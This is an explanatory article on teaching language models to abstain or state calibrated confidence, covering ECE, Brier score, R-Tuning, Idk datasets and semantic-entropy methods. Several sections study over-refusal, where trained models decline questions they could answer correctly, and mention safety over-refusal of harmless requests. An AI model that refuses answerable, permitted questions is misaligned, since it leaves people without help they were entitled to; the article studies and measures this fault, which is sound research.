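# Teaching language models to abstain or state uncertainty from coarse labels, and how their calibration holds up on new kinds of questions

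## What do confidence, calibration and abstention mean for a language model?

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When asked a factual question, it will produce an answer, and a guess usually reads just like an answer the model gets right every time. Developers can train the model to abstain, which means to decline to answer, usually by saying "I don't know", when its answer is too likely to be wrong. They can instead train it to state a confidence, such as "70%", and let the reader decide whether to rely on the answer. Both kinds of training need labels, and the easiest labels to collect are coarse, meaning that they have few possible values or that many different questions share the same label. Examples are a right-or-wrong mark on each answer, a "sure" or "unsure" tag, and the model's average accuracy on a whole type of question.

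Telling a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer doesn't reliably work. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement between the dates was a sign that the answers were unreliable, and such disagreement is one of several signals researchers use to measure a model's confidence.

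### Four sources of confidence

Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that an answer is right. Its most direct source is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer, which works well when the answer is a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's largest models at the time gave well-calibrated probabilities to the letters of multiple-choice options. Free text is harder because the probability of one answer is split among its phrasings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A low probability may therefore only mean that the claim can be phrased in many ways.

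P(True) avoids the phrasing problem. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads off the probability of the token "True". In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compute P(True) from the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. They subtract the logit of "False" from the logit of "True" and use the logistic function to convert the difference to a value between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives 0.5 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a related measure, P(IK), for "I know", which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly.

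Verbalized confidence is confidence that the model writes out, as a number or a word. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to do this in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. Ordinary users can read verbalized confidence, and getting it requires no access to the model's internals. But the same word can stand for very different probabilities. In studies of human speakers collected in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), "possible" stood for anything from 17% to 89%.

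The last source of confidence is agreement among repeated answers. One can sample ten answers, group those that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven of the ten mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7.

These numbers can differ substantially for the same model on the same questions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) measured all of them except token probabilities on GPT-3.5 with 1,000 trivia questions. The calibration error was 0.140 for agreement, 0.164 for P(True) and 0.068 for verbalized confidence. However, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement is well calibrated in base models, which are trained only to predict text, and that instruction tuning by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning before the answer both break this calibration. A claim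 that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete without the confidence measure used.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its observed accuracy: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. In symbols,

Pr(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p the model uses.

A single answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated, because calibration is a property of a set of answers. A model that is calibrated on one set of questions may not be calibrated on another.

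The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. For example, if a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, the gap is 15 points. If it gives another 40 answers at 50% confidence and gets 22 right, the gap is 5 points. Its ECE is then 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, or 0.11. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each bin, and Tian and colleagues describe squaring the gaps, so ECE figures from different papers are only loosely comparable.

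The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. An answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right, which makes it a candidate for a training reward. It measures both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so an improvement may come from either.

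AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two correct answers have confidences 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average. Halving every confidence of a well-calibrated model would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

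Two more measures apply to a model that may abstain. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those questions. A model that answers 40 out of 100 questions and gets 10 of those wrong has a coverage of 40% and a selective risk of 25%. Each measure is easy to improve alone, because a model can maximize coverage by answering everything or keep its risk low by answering only the question it is surest of.

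Calibration alone is just as easy to achieve. A model that is right on 60 questions out of 100 and attaches "60%" to every answer has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, and its Brier score is 0.24. Suppose a second model with the same accuracy says "90%" on half of the questions, where it is right nine times in ten, and "30%" on the other half, where it is right three times in ten. Its ECE is also zero, but its AUROC is 0.81 and its Brier score is 0.15. ECE can't distinguish the two models, but only the second model's confidence helps anyone decide which answers to check.

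### Abstention as a bet

To decide when to abstain, one has to say what a mistake costs. Terven and colleagues use a convenient rule. Pick a number τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer earns −τ, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ.

Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than τ, the answering threshold. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, so an answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.15 on average and the model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule on a different scale, with 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of τ/(1 − τ) for a wrong one, so at τ = 0.9 one mistake cancels nine correct answers.

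Ordinary accuracy scoring is equivalent to setting τ = 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know".

The threshold comes from the costs, and the model has no say in it. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, works through the case of an umbrella. If getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing, you should take it whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. Someone who minds the rain less can use the same forecast with a higher threshold. Here are the two models from above under four thresholds, with the mean score per question:

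| Threshold τ | Always "60%": coverage | Always "60%": mean score | "90%" or "30%": coverage | "90%" or "30%": mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.40 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.10 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The models do equally well when the penalty for a mistake is very small, because they should all answer every question, and when it is very large, because they should all abstain. For penalties in between, the constant model can still only answer every question or none.

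When a model abstains by saying "I don't know", it indicates only that its confidence, p, is no higher than some threshold. A calibrated number lets each user apply their own threshold, whereas a habit of abstaining has one built in, often one that nobody chose on purpose. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the threshold because, without it, no single model is best unless it is always right.

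Over-refusal means abstaining on questions that the model would have answered correctly. Some of it is unavoidable. At τ = 0.70, the second model abstains on 50 questions in 100 and would have answered 15 of them correctly, but abstaining is still the better choice on each of the 50. Over-refusal is a fault in training only where it exceeds what the threshold requires.

### Three places where coarseness enters

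People call a training method "coarse" or "binary" for three quite different reasons, and often confuse them.

The evidence for how confident a model should be can be coarse. Each answer is labeled only right or wrong, even if the model should be 70% confident on that kind of question. Enough of these labels still support a fine-grained estimate. If 70 of 100 similar answers are marked "True", the single prediction with the lowest loss across all 100 is 0.7.

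The target, meaning what the developer trains the model to reproduce, can be coarse. A sure/unsure tag has only two values. A group-level target gives every question in a set the same number, the model's average accuracy over that set, though the number may look precise (37%, say).

The model's output can also be coarse. A model that learns only the phrases "I am sure" and "I am unsure" cannot state 70% confidence, however much evidence went into the labels.

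A model's confidence scores need not be as coarse or as fine-grained as the labels it was trained on, as Lin and colleagues showed by training GPT-3 in two ways. For verbalized confidence, they labelled each arithmetic answer with the model's percentage accuracy on that type of problem. A correct answer such as 10 × 10 = 100 could therefore get a low label, because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. The output was also coarse, since the trained model seemed to produce a percentage only if that exact token had appeared in training. For the other method, their version of P(True), they labelled each answer only True or False, but the resulting probability could take any value between 0 and 1.

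Language models often state confidence in coarse steps even when they haven't been trained to. Dai and Wang asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. For every model, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than the scale from 0 to 100. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, both models gave their numeric confidences only in multiples of 0.1.

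The token probabilities may still contain some of the missing detail. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a method that averages over the digits a model might have written. If the model puts 60% on "90" and 40% on "70", the estimate is 82%, while the written answer would be "90". The same method applies to a sure/unsure tag, since the probability of the word "sure" is a graded number.

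### What the probability refers to

"The probability of being right" is an odd phrase for a model that always gives the same answer to a question. If a model always gives 1871 as a chemist's birth year, it is either right every time or wrong every time, so a 30% probability of being right can't mean that it is right 30% of the times it is asked.

The 30% has to come from other questions. Höltgen argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which picks out only some features of a situation and turns them into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that her risk of breast cancer was 87%, they had presumably placed her among women with a particular gene mutation and quoted the frequency in that class. Doctors who used different categories would have quoted a different figure. Probabilities of this kind don't require chance in the world itself, and calibrated forecasts would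 be useful even if everything were determined in advance.

For a language model, the features are whatever its internal computation represents about the question and the answer. The model might be unable to distinguish the chemist's case from a thousand others with a rare name and a faint association with a date, and it might be right on 300 of them. Then 30% is the correct confidence for each of the thousand, although each answer is either right or wrong. The probability of being right is the model's accuracy over the questions it cannot tell apart. A model with more information would split the thousand into smaller groups, and one with perfect information would assign only 0% or 100%.

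Agreement among repeated answers measures consistency, not accuracy. The model that always says 1871 agrees with itself completely even if the answer is wrong, and Terven and colleagues note that checking for agreement can therefore miss consistent errors. Definitions of calibration are also often ambiguous. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) collects several that could refer either to how often the model is right, which is what abstention depends on, or to how often a label occurs for a given input.

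A model may give the same confidence to questions it can tell apart. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked the model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and used agreement to score its confidence in each answer. Confidence closely matched accuracy over the whole set because errors in different groups cancelled out. When the results were split by nationality, the match was still satisfactory for Americans and French people but poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, call the resulting loss the grouping loss, and show that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have it. Chen and colleagues also grouped questions by the model's internal representation of them and again found groups with the same confidence but different accuracy,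 which suggests the model had information that its confidence didn't reflect.

### Difficulty shift and content shift

The correct confidence is the model's accuracy over a class of questions, so it can change when the mix of questions changes, even if the model and its answers stay the same. A difference between training and test questions is called distribution shift. For confidence, the two kinds are difficulty shift, a change in how often the model is right, and content shift, a change in subject or format.

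Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, where its median accuracy across problem types was 21%. One test set differed from these problems in both content and difficulty. Its questions had several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208, and median accuracy was 65%, so a calibrated model had to be much more confident on this unfamiliar material than on the training problems. Another test set, of multiplication and division problems, also had new content but was much closer to the training set in difficulty.

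Their baseline, a single constant confidence fitted to the training questions, shows why the two kinds of shift need separate names. It ignored content, yet it was off by 31 percentage points on the first test set and only 8.5 on the second. A small calibration error on a new subject may therefore mean only that the subject was about as hard as the old one. Content shift can also do harm when average accuracy is unchanged. If long numbers signaled a likely wrong answer in training but not in the new subject, the model's confidence may stop separating right answers from wrong ones. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy would miss this.

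## How is a model taught to say "I don't know" from right-or-wrong labels?

A developer can teach a model to abstain by checking which training questions it already answers correctly, then fine-tuning it to respond differently to the others. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, purpose-made set of examples. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), short for refusal-aware instruction tuning, set out the version of this method that later researchers copied, modified or used as a baseline.

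They first offered an explanation for why models guess. A model learns almost all of its factual knowledge in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on questions paired with correct answers. Some of those answers are facts the model never learned, so these examples train it to give a specific answer without any basis for one, and no example shows it how to decline.

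Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) found some evidence for this in *Alignment for Honesty*. They collected 1,000 easy questions that Llama-2-Chat-13B answered correctly, then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 trivia questions with their answers. It very likely did not know about a quarter of those answers. Afterwards it got only 87.7% of the easy questions right. When they replaced the answers it did not know with refusals in the training data, it got 95.9% right.

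### The R-Tuning recipe

1. Run the pre-trained model once over the training questions and compare its answers with the answer key. The questions it gets right form the certain set, and the rest form the uncertain set.
2. Turn each question into a training example made up of the question, the correct answer, the prompt "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and a tag. The tag is "I am sure" in the certain set and "I am unsure" in the uncertain set.
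3. Fine-tune the model on these examples with the usual loss for language models.
4. At test time, let the model answer a new question, append the same prompt and the words "I am", and let the model complete the sentence.

The loss in step 3 is the average of −log P(token | all preceding tokens) over the tokens of the answer and the tag, excluding those of the question. If an example ends in "unsure", that word adds 1.61 to the sum when the model gave it a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 when the probability was 0.9.

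Suppose the test question "Where did Hippolyte Le Bas die?", whose correct answer is Paris, had been a training question. If the model answers "Paris" in step 1, the training example gives "Paris" and ends with "I am sure". If the model answers "Lyon", the example still gives "Paris" but ends with "I am unsure". Ordinary fine-tuning would use "Paris" in both cases and add no tag.

The tag depends on a single answer, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. This matters most for multiple-choice questions, where a model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time and gets the tag "I am sure" each time it is.

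Although each tag has only two values, the trained model gives the word "sure" a graded probability. A developer who takes the likelier of the two words is in effect using an answering threshold τ of 0.5, but can choose any other threshold by reading the probability. Zhang and colleagues list the two-word output as a limitation of their method, but their evaluation scores each answer by a weighted combination of the probability of the answer and the probability of "sure".

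### Keeping the answer or replacing it

Zhang and colleagues call the recipe above padding, because it keeps the correct answer and adds a tag. They also tried replacement, in which each example in the uncertain set has a refusal instead of an answer. They drew the refusals from a list of 16 phrases, such as "It is impossible to know."

| Model's answer in step 1 | Ordinary fine-tuning | Padding | Replacement |
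|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (correct) | Paris | Paris, "I am sure" | Paris |
| Lyon (wrong) | Paris | Paris, "I am unsure" | "It is impossible to know." |

Padding trains the model to answer every question and then say whether it is sure. The tag "I am unsure" was assigned because the model had answered "Lyon", but in the training example it follows the correct answer, "Paris". Every answer in the training data is correct, so the model never sees a wrong answer followed by "unsure". It can learn which questions it tends to fail, but it gets no practice at spotting a wrong answer. In this respect the tag is closer to P(IK), which predicts success from the question alone, than to P(True), which judges a particular answer.

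Replacement trains the model to decide whether to answer. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions about people, places and organisations, LLaMA-13B answered 44% of the questions after replacement training and was right on 87% of those. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered every question and was right on 67%. Out of 100 questions, replacement training therefore gave 38 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 56 refusals, compared with 67 correct and 33 wrong after ordinary fine-tuning. Under the scoring rule with threshold τ, replacement training scores higher only if τ is above about 0.5, so ordinary fine-tuning is better for users who mind mistakes less than that.

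LLaMA-13B tended to refuse the questions it was more likely to get wrong. Before fine-tuning, it was right on 42% of all these questions, but on 79% of the ones it later chose to answer. The smallest model, OpenLLaMA-3B, did much worse on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It answered only 6% of them and got 22% of those right, slightly worse than random guessing.

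Zhang and colleagues preferred padding for their main experiments because replacement discards correct answers that the model could have learned from and never gives both an answer and a confidence. As a compromise, they also tried a first round of replacement training, then trained the model on each question towards either the correct answer or the refusal, whichever had the lower loss. On ParaRel questions from domains (kinds of fact) absent from training, LLaMA-13B then answered 56% with 60% accuracy, compared with 30% answered and 76% accuracy after replacement alone.

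### Tagging questions without checking the answers

The label-free variant, R-Tuning-U, chooses the tags without an answer key. The developer samples ten answers to each question and computes their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where the sum runs over the distinct answers and p(a) is the share of the ten samples that gave answer a. If all ten samples are "Paris", u is 0. With seven "Paris", two "Lyon" and one "Rome", u is 0.80. With ten different answers, it reaches its maximum of 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the tag "I am unsure" and the other half get "I am sure". The examples still include the correct answers, so the developer needs an answer key after all, only not for the tags.

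The 50% cut is arbitrary because it tags half the training questions "unsure" however many the model gets wrong, while the right share depends on how hard the questions are for the model. If the model can answer 90% of them, at least 40 of every 50 questions tagged "unsure" are ones it would get right. If it can answer only 10%, at least 40 of every 50 tagged "sure" are ones it would get wrong. The method also misses consistent errors, since a model that wrongly answers "Lyon" in all ten samples still gets the tag "I am sure".

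Despite this, the variant did about as well as the original. Zhang and colleagues compared the two with three models on four test sets, and the label-free tags gave a better ranking of answers in 8 of the 12 comparisons (all six on ParaRel but only two of six on MMLU).

### What the average-precision scores measure

The ranking measure in these comparisons was average precision (AP). It is calculated by sorting all the answers from most to least confident, finding the share of answers so far that are correct at each correct answer, and averaging those shares. If the order is right, wrong, right, wrong, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the AP is 0.83. An AP of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one.

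The researchers split both datasets by domain, trained on some domains, and tested on new questions from both those domains and the remaining ones. The table gives AP in percent, with R-Tuning (padding) first and ordinary fine-tuning second.

| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains | 93.23 / 92.89 | 93.64 / 93.32 | 94.44 / 94.00 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 69.41 / 68.42 | 74.61 / 78.08 | 77.30 / 64.12 |
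| MMLU, same domains | 24.96 / 24.19 | 59.05 / 58.16 | 68.87 / 51.93 |
| MMLU, new domains | 24.75 / 26.08 | 68.69 / 66.38 | 77.41 / 67.38 |

R-Tuning is ahead in ten of the twelve comparisons, but mostly by a point or less. The large gains all come from LLaMA-13B, including 77.41 against 67.38 on MMLU questions from new domains. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method improves with model size. But part of the gap at 13B comes from a weak baseline. On ParaRel questions from new domains, ordinary fine-tuning scored 78.08 with the 7B model, 3.5 points above R-Tuning, but only 64.12 with the 13B model.

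Zhang and colleagues conclude from these scores that R-Tuning is better calibrated, but AP doesn't measure calibration. Like AUROC, it depends only on how the answers are ordered by confidence.

AP also rises with accuracy. If a model assigns confidence at random, its AP is roughly equal to its accuracy. For example, OpenLLaMA-3B's AP on MMLU is about 25%, as one would expect from guessing among four options with uninformative confidence. A higher AP can therefore mean that the model ranks its answers better, gets more of them right, or both. The comparison also uses two kinds of confidence, since only R-Tuning has a probability of "sure".

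*R-Tuning* measures calibration directly, but only for the label-free variant. The baseline was an ordinarily fine-tuned model that answered each question ten times, and its confidence was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. For LLaMA-13B on ParaRel questions from the training domains, expected calibration error was 0.064 with the variant and 0.228 with the baseline. In new domains, it was 0.124 and 0.258. The variant was clearly better calibrated than the baseline, but its calibration error almost doubled in new domains, where it was right on 48% of questions with an average confidence of 61%.

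### Where other methods draw the line

R-Tuning counts a question as known if the model's single answer is correct. Three related methods sample ten answers instead, so they can choose where to set the threshold for a known question. Yang and colleagues use the most lenient rule. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the strictest, and calls its training sets "Idk" (I don't know) datasets. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) uses entropy, as the label-free variant of R-Tuning does, but computes it over the meanings of the answers.

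| Method | A question is known if | Training target for unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | the model's one answer is correct | correct answer and "I am unsure" |
| Label-free R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | its entropy is in the lower half | correct answer and "I am unsure" |
| Alignment for Honesty (Yang and colleagues) | at least one of ten answers is correct | refusal |
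| Idk datasets (Cheng and colleagues) | all ten answers are correct | refusal |
| Semantic entropy (Tjandra and colleagues) | entropy over meanings is below a tuned threshold | refusal |

The lenient and strict rules disagree about almost every question that the model gets right only some of the time. If a model gets a question right in half of its samples, Yang and colleagues will almost certainly label it known, and Cheng and colleagues will almost certainly label it unknown (the chance of ten correct answers in a row is one in a thousand). For a question to be more likely to count as known than unknown, the model must get it right more than 93% of the time under the strict rule, but only 7% under the lenient rule. Both labels therefore depend on a decision about how much risk to accept, as well as on what the model knows.

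#### Idk datasets

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. They counted correct answers and refusals of questions labeled unknown as truthful. Prompting the model to say when it didn't know gave 67% truthful responses, and fine-tuning raised this to 75%. But the fine-tuned model also refused questions labeled known, and these refusals made up 19% of all responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, recovered some of the answers lost to these refusals and raised the truthful total to 78%.

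Cheng and colleagues also report that a stricter rule makes the model more truthful. This result is partly built into their measure, which gives credit for refusing questions labeled unknown, because a stricter rule labels more questions that way. The problem is worse on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that they used to test the model on unfamiliar material. The strict rule labels 75.35% of those questions as unknown, so a model that refused every question would have outscored their best trained model, which scored 72.30%.

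One of their experiments tested whether the labels have to come from the model being trained. Llama-2's responses were truthful 75% of the time when it was trained on labels made from its own answers, 69% with labels from Mistral's answers, and 62% with labels from Baichuan's. They conclude that the labels must match the model's own knowledge. That is plausible, but the Mistral and Baichuan datasets also contained more refusals, which by itself would make Llama-2 refuse more.

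#### Alignment for Honesty

After Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat-13B with their lenient rule, it declined 48% of the TriviaQA questions that it had failed before training and still couldn't answer, and 10% of those it had previously answered correctly. To retain more information from the ten samples, they also tried a version called Multisample, which makes each sample a separate training example and replaces each wrong answer with a refusal. A question with nine correct samples therefore yields nine answers and one refusal. With Multisample, the two refusal rates rose to 68% and 16%. This is an early sign that the proportion of correct samples is useful, but Multisample also got about five times as much training, because it had ten times as many examples and went through them once, while the basic version went through its examples twice.

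#### Semantic entropy

Tjandra and colleagues count distinct answers by meaning rather than wording. Label-free R-Tuning treats "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as different answers because the strings differ, so ten paraphrases of one answer would get the maximum entropy of 2.30. Tjandra and colleagues use a second language model to group sampled answers that imply each other in the context of the question. They then compute entropy over the groups, so ten paraphrases get an entropy of 0.

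They also dropped the 50% cut and instead trained a model at each of nine thresholds between 0.25 and 2.25, keeping the one that did best on held-out questions. For known questions, the training target was the model's own answer, so training needed no answer key. They still needed one to choose the threshold, because they had to know which held-out answers were correct.

Each method's score is its distance from a perfect record, in which the model answers every question correctly, so lower is better. For a model that never abstains, the score equals its error rate. On questions from the same datasets as the training questions, with answers in full sentences, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.380 before training, 0.364 with semantic entropy, 0.399 with R-Tuning and 0.521 with R-Tuning's label-free variant. The gain from semantic entropy over no training was therefore small. With answers of a few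 words, the label-free variant scored 0.438 and semantic entropy 0.428, so grouping by meaning mattered mainly for longer answers. The comparison used a version of R-Tuning with replacement rather than padding, so it doesn't show that the original recipe makes a model worse.

### Is refusal a "meta-skill"?

Zhang and colleagues also claim that the refusal R-Tuning teaches is a "meta-skill", meaning that it doesn't depend on the task and grows stronger when a model trains on several tasks together. If so, a developer could teach it once on convenient questions and rely on it for any task.

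Their main evidence is an experiment with a mixture of five datasets. On HaluEval-QA, which wasn't in the mixture, R-Tuning had a higher AP than ordinary fine-tuning with all three models, by between 1 and 5 points. However, HaluEval-QA asks questions about a given passage, as does HotpotQA, one of the five training sets. Results on the training tasks were uneven. With LLaMA-7B, R-Tuning gained almost 16 points on HotpotQA but lost about 10 points each on MMLU and on WiCE, where the model has to judge whether a text supports a claim. Averaged over all six datasets, the two methods were nearly equal, at 69.11 and 68.94. The experiment compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same five tasks, so it didn't test the claim directly. A direct test would train one model on a single task and another on five, then compare them on the same unseen questions.

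They also tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as how long an invented animal lives. R-Tuning refused between 87% and 99% of them, while ordinary fine-tuning refused at most 35%. But these test sets contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Cheng and colleagues found that a prompt alone made Llama-2-7b-chat refuse 92% of questions about invented entities.

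Yang and colleagues have the clearest evidence against the claim. They trained Llama-2-Chat-13B on TriviaQA to put its confidence into words or decline. On another set of open-ended factual questions, it declined 51% of those it couldn't answer correctly before or after training. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, the figure was 2.6%, even though the model got about half of the questions wrong. R-Tuning also did far worse on three other question sets than on the one used for training when An and Xu tested it in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025). The experiments support transfer between similar kinds of question, but not a task-independent skill.

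### What later work has kept

These methods date from 2023 and 2024 and were tested on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Newer methods reuse parts of them. An and Xu also train a model to follow its answer with "sure" or "unsure", and they sample ten answers and group them by meaning, as Tjandra and colleagues did. They object mainly to the earlier methods' use of a single label for the whole question. They judge each sample separately, using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and receives a reward for each. If seven of ten samples mean "Paris" and three mean "Lyon", the model is rewarded for saying "sure" after "Paris" and "unsure" after "Lyon". A separate reward for correct answers keeps the model from gaining by confidently repeating one wrong answer. The model still expresses its confidence with one of two words, and the cutoff is a group of five samples.

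Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, adapt the known/unknown split to systems that look up documents before answering. Like Cheng and colleagues, they use the share of correct answers among several samples to decide whether the model can answer without documents. They then ask GPT-4o whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. The model should refuse only if neither its own knowledge nor the passages provide the answer, and they teach it to do so using DPO, with a fixed "I don't know" as the preferred response. They include the correct answer among the rejected responses for those questions, because they regard giving it without evidence as speculation. Padding instead trains the model to give the correct answer with a warning attached.

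How methods set the threshold has changed more. In the older methods, the labeling rule determines it, so making a model more or less cautious requires relabeling the data and training again. Cheng and colleagues already tried to avoid this by combining the datasets from all ten of their cutoffs and stating in each prompt how cautious to be. In the scoring rule that Terven and colleagues used in 2026, the threshold is instead an explicit number, τ.

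## Why do models trained on known and unknown questions refuse too much?

Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" usually makes it decline some questions it used to get right. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, trained LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA with the replacement version of R-Tuning. Before training, the model got 66.8% of the test questions right and 33.2% wrong. Afterwards it got 45.4% right, got 13.2% wrong and refused 41.4%, so it lost slightly more correct answers than wrong ones.

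Zhu and colleagues attribute the excessive refusals to the training labels, and they propose cleaning those labels with a method called CRaFT (Certainty Represented Knowledge Flow for Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning).

Over-refusal has another meaning in AI safety, where *OR-Bench* (2024) uses it for refusing a harmless request, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. Training for one kind of refusal can affect the other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used CRaFT to teach models to refuse unknown questions, and found that they gave far fewer correct answers when safety training came before CRaFT, but not when it came after.

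### How to count needless refusals

A model that refuses gives no answer to check, so Yang and colleagues use the original model's answers to decide which refusals were unnecessary. Their over-conservativeness score is the refusal rate on questions the model answered correctly before training. Their prudence score is the refusal rate on questions it couldn't answer before training and still can't. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness.

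Zhu and colleagues object that fine-tuning also changes which questions the model can answer. They imagine two models that start with 50 right and 50 wrong answers. After training, model A has 30 right, 20 wrong and 50 refused, while model B has 30 right, 15 wrong and 55 refused. B is better because it has as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. But A's honesty score is 0.800 and B's is only 0.794, because B refuses five more of the questions it used to get right than A does. B has also learned to answer five questions it used to get wrong, which counts only indirectly toward the score.

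Their alternative, the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS), uses only the totals. They define it as a ratio of areas, but it simplifies to

THS = C − W × (C₀ / W₀),

where C and W are the shares of correct and wrong answers after training, and C₀ and W₀ are the same shares before training. This is the scoring rule from earlier, with the answering threshold τ set to the original model's accuracy. On MMLU, τ is 0.67 for LLaMA3 and 0.46 for the weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat. THS therefore penalizes a mistake more heavily if the model was better to begin with, so scores for different models aren't on the same scale.

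### Static conflict

Zhu and colleagues use the term "static conflict" for cases where questions that the model represents similarly get opposite labels. Suppose a model has learned very little about two architects, Arnaud and Bertin. For each, it gives a 55% probability that he died in Paris and 45% that he died in Lyon, so it answers "Paris" both times. Arnaud did die in Paris, so his question counts as known, but Bertin died in Lyon, so his question gets the label "I don't know". If the model represents the two questions in nearly the same way, it has no basis for learning to answer one and refuse the other.

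Zhu and colleagues measured such conflicts by comparing the model's internal representations of the training questions. They counted an "I don't know" example as conflicting if its cosine similarity to at least one known example exceeded a cutoff (a similarity of 1 means the two representations point in the same direction). They report a significant rate of conflict even at a cutoff of 0.97.

One possible explanation is that whether an answer is correct depends on the answer key as well as on the model, and the key can differ between two questions that the model treats alike. This is simpler than the proposal that a tiny change in the representation can make the probability of the correct answer jump. That proposal can't be quite right, because the function that turns representations into probabilities is smooth.

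Static conflict doesn't favor refusal by itself. A model trained on a group of similar questions tends to learn how common each label is and give the more common response to all of them. If 60 of 100 questions are labeled "I don't know", it refuses all 100, including 40 it would have got right. If only 40 have that label, it answers all 100 and gets 40 wrong.

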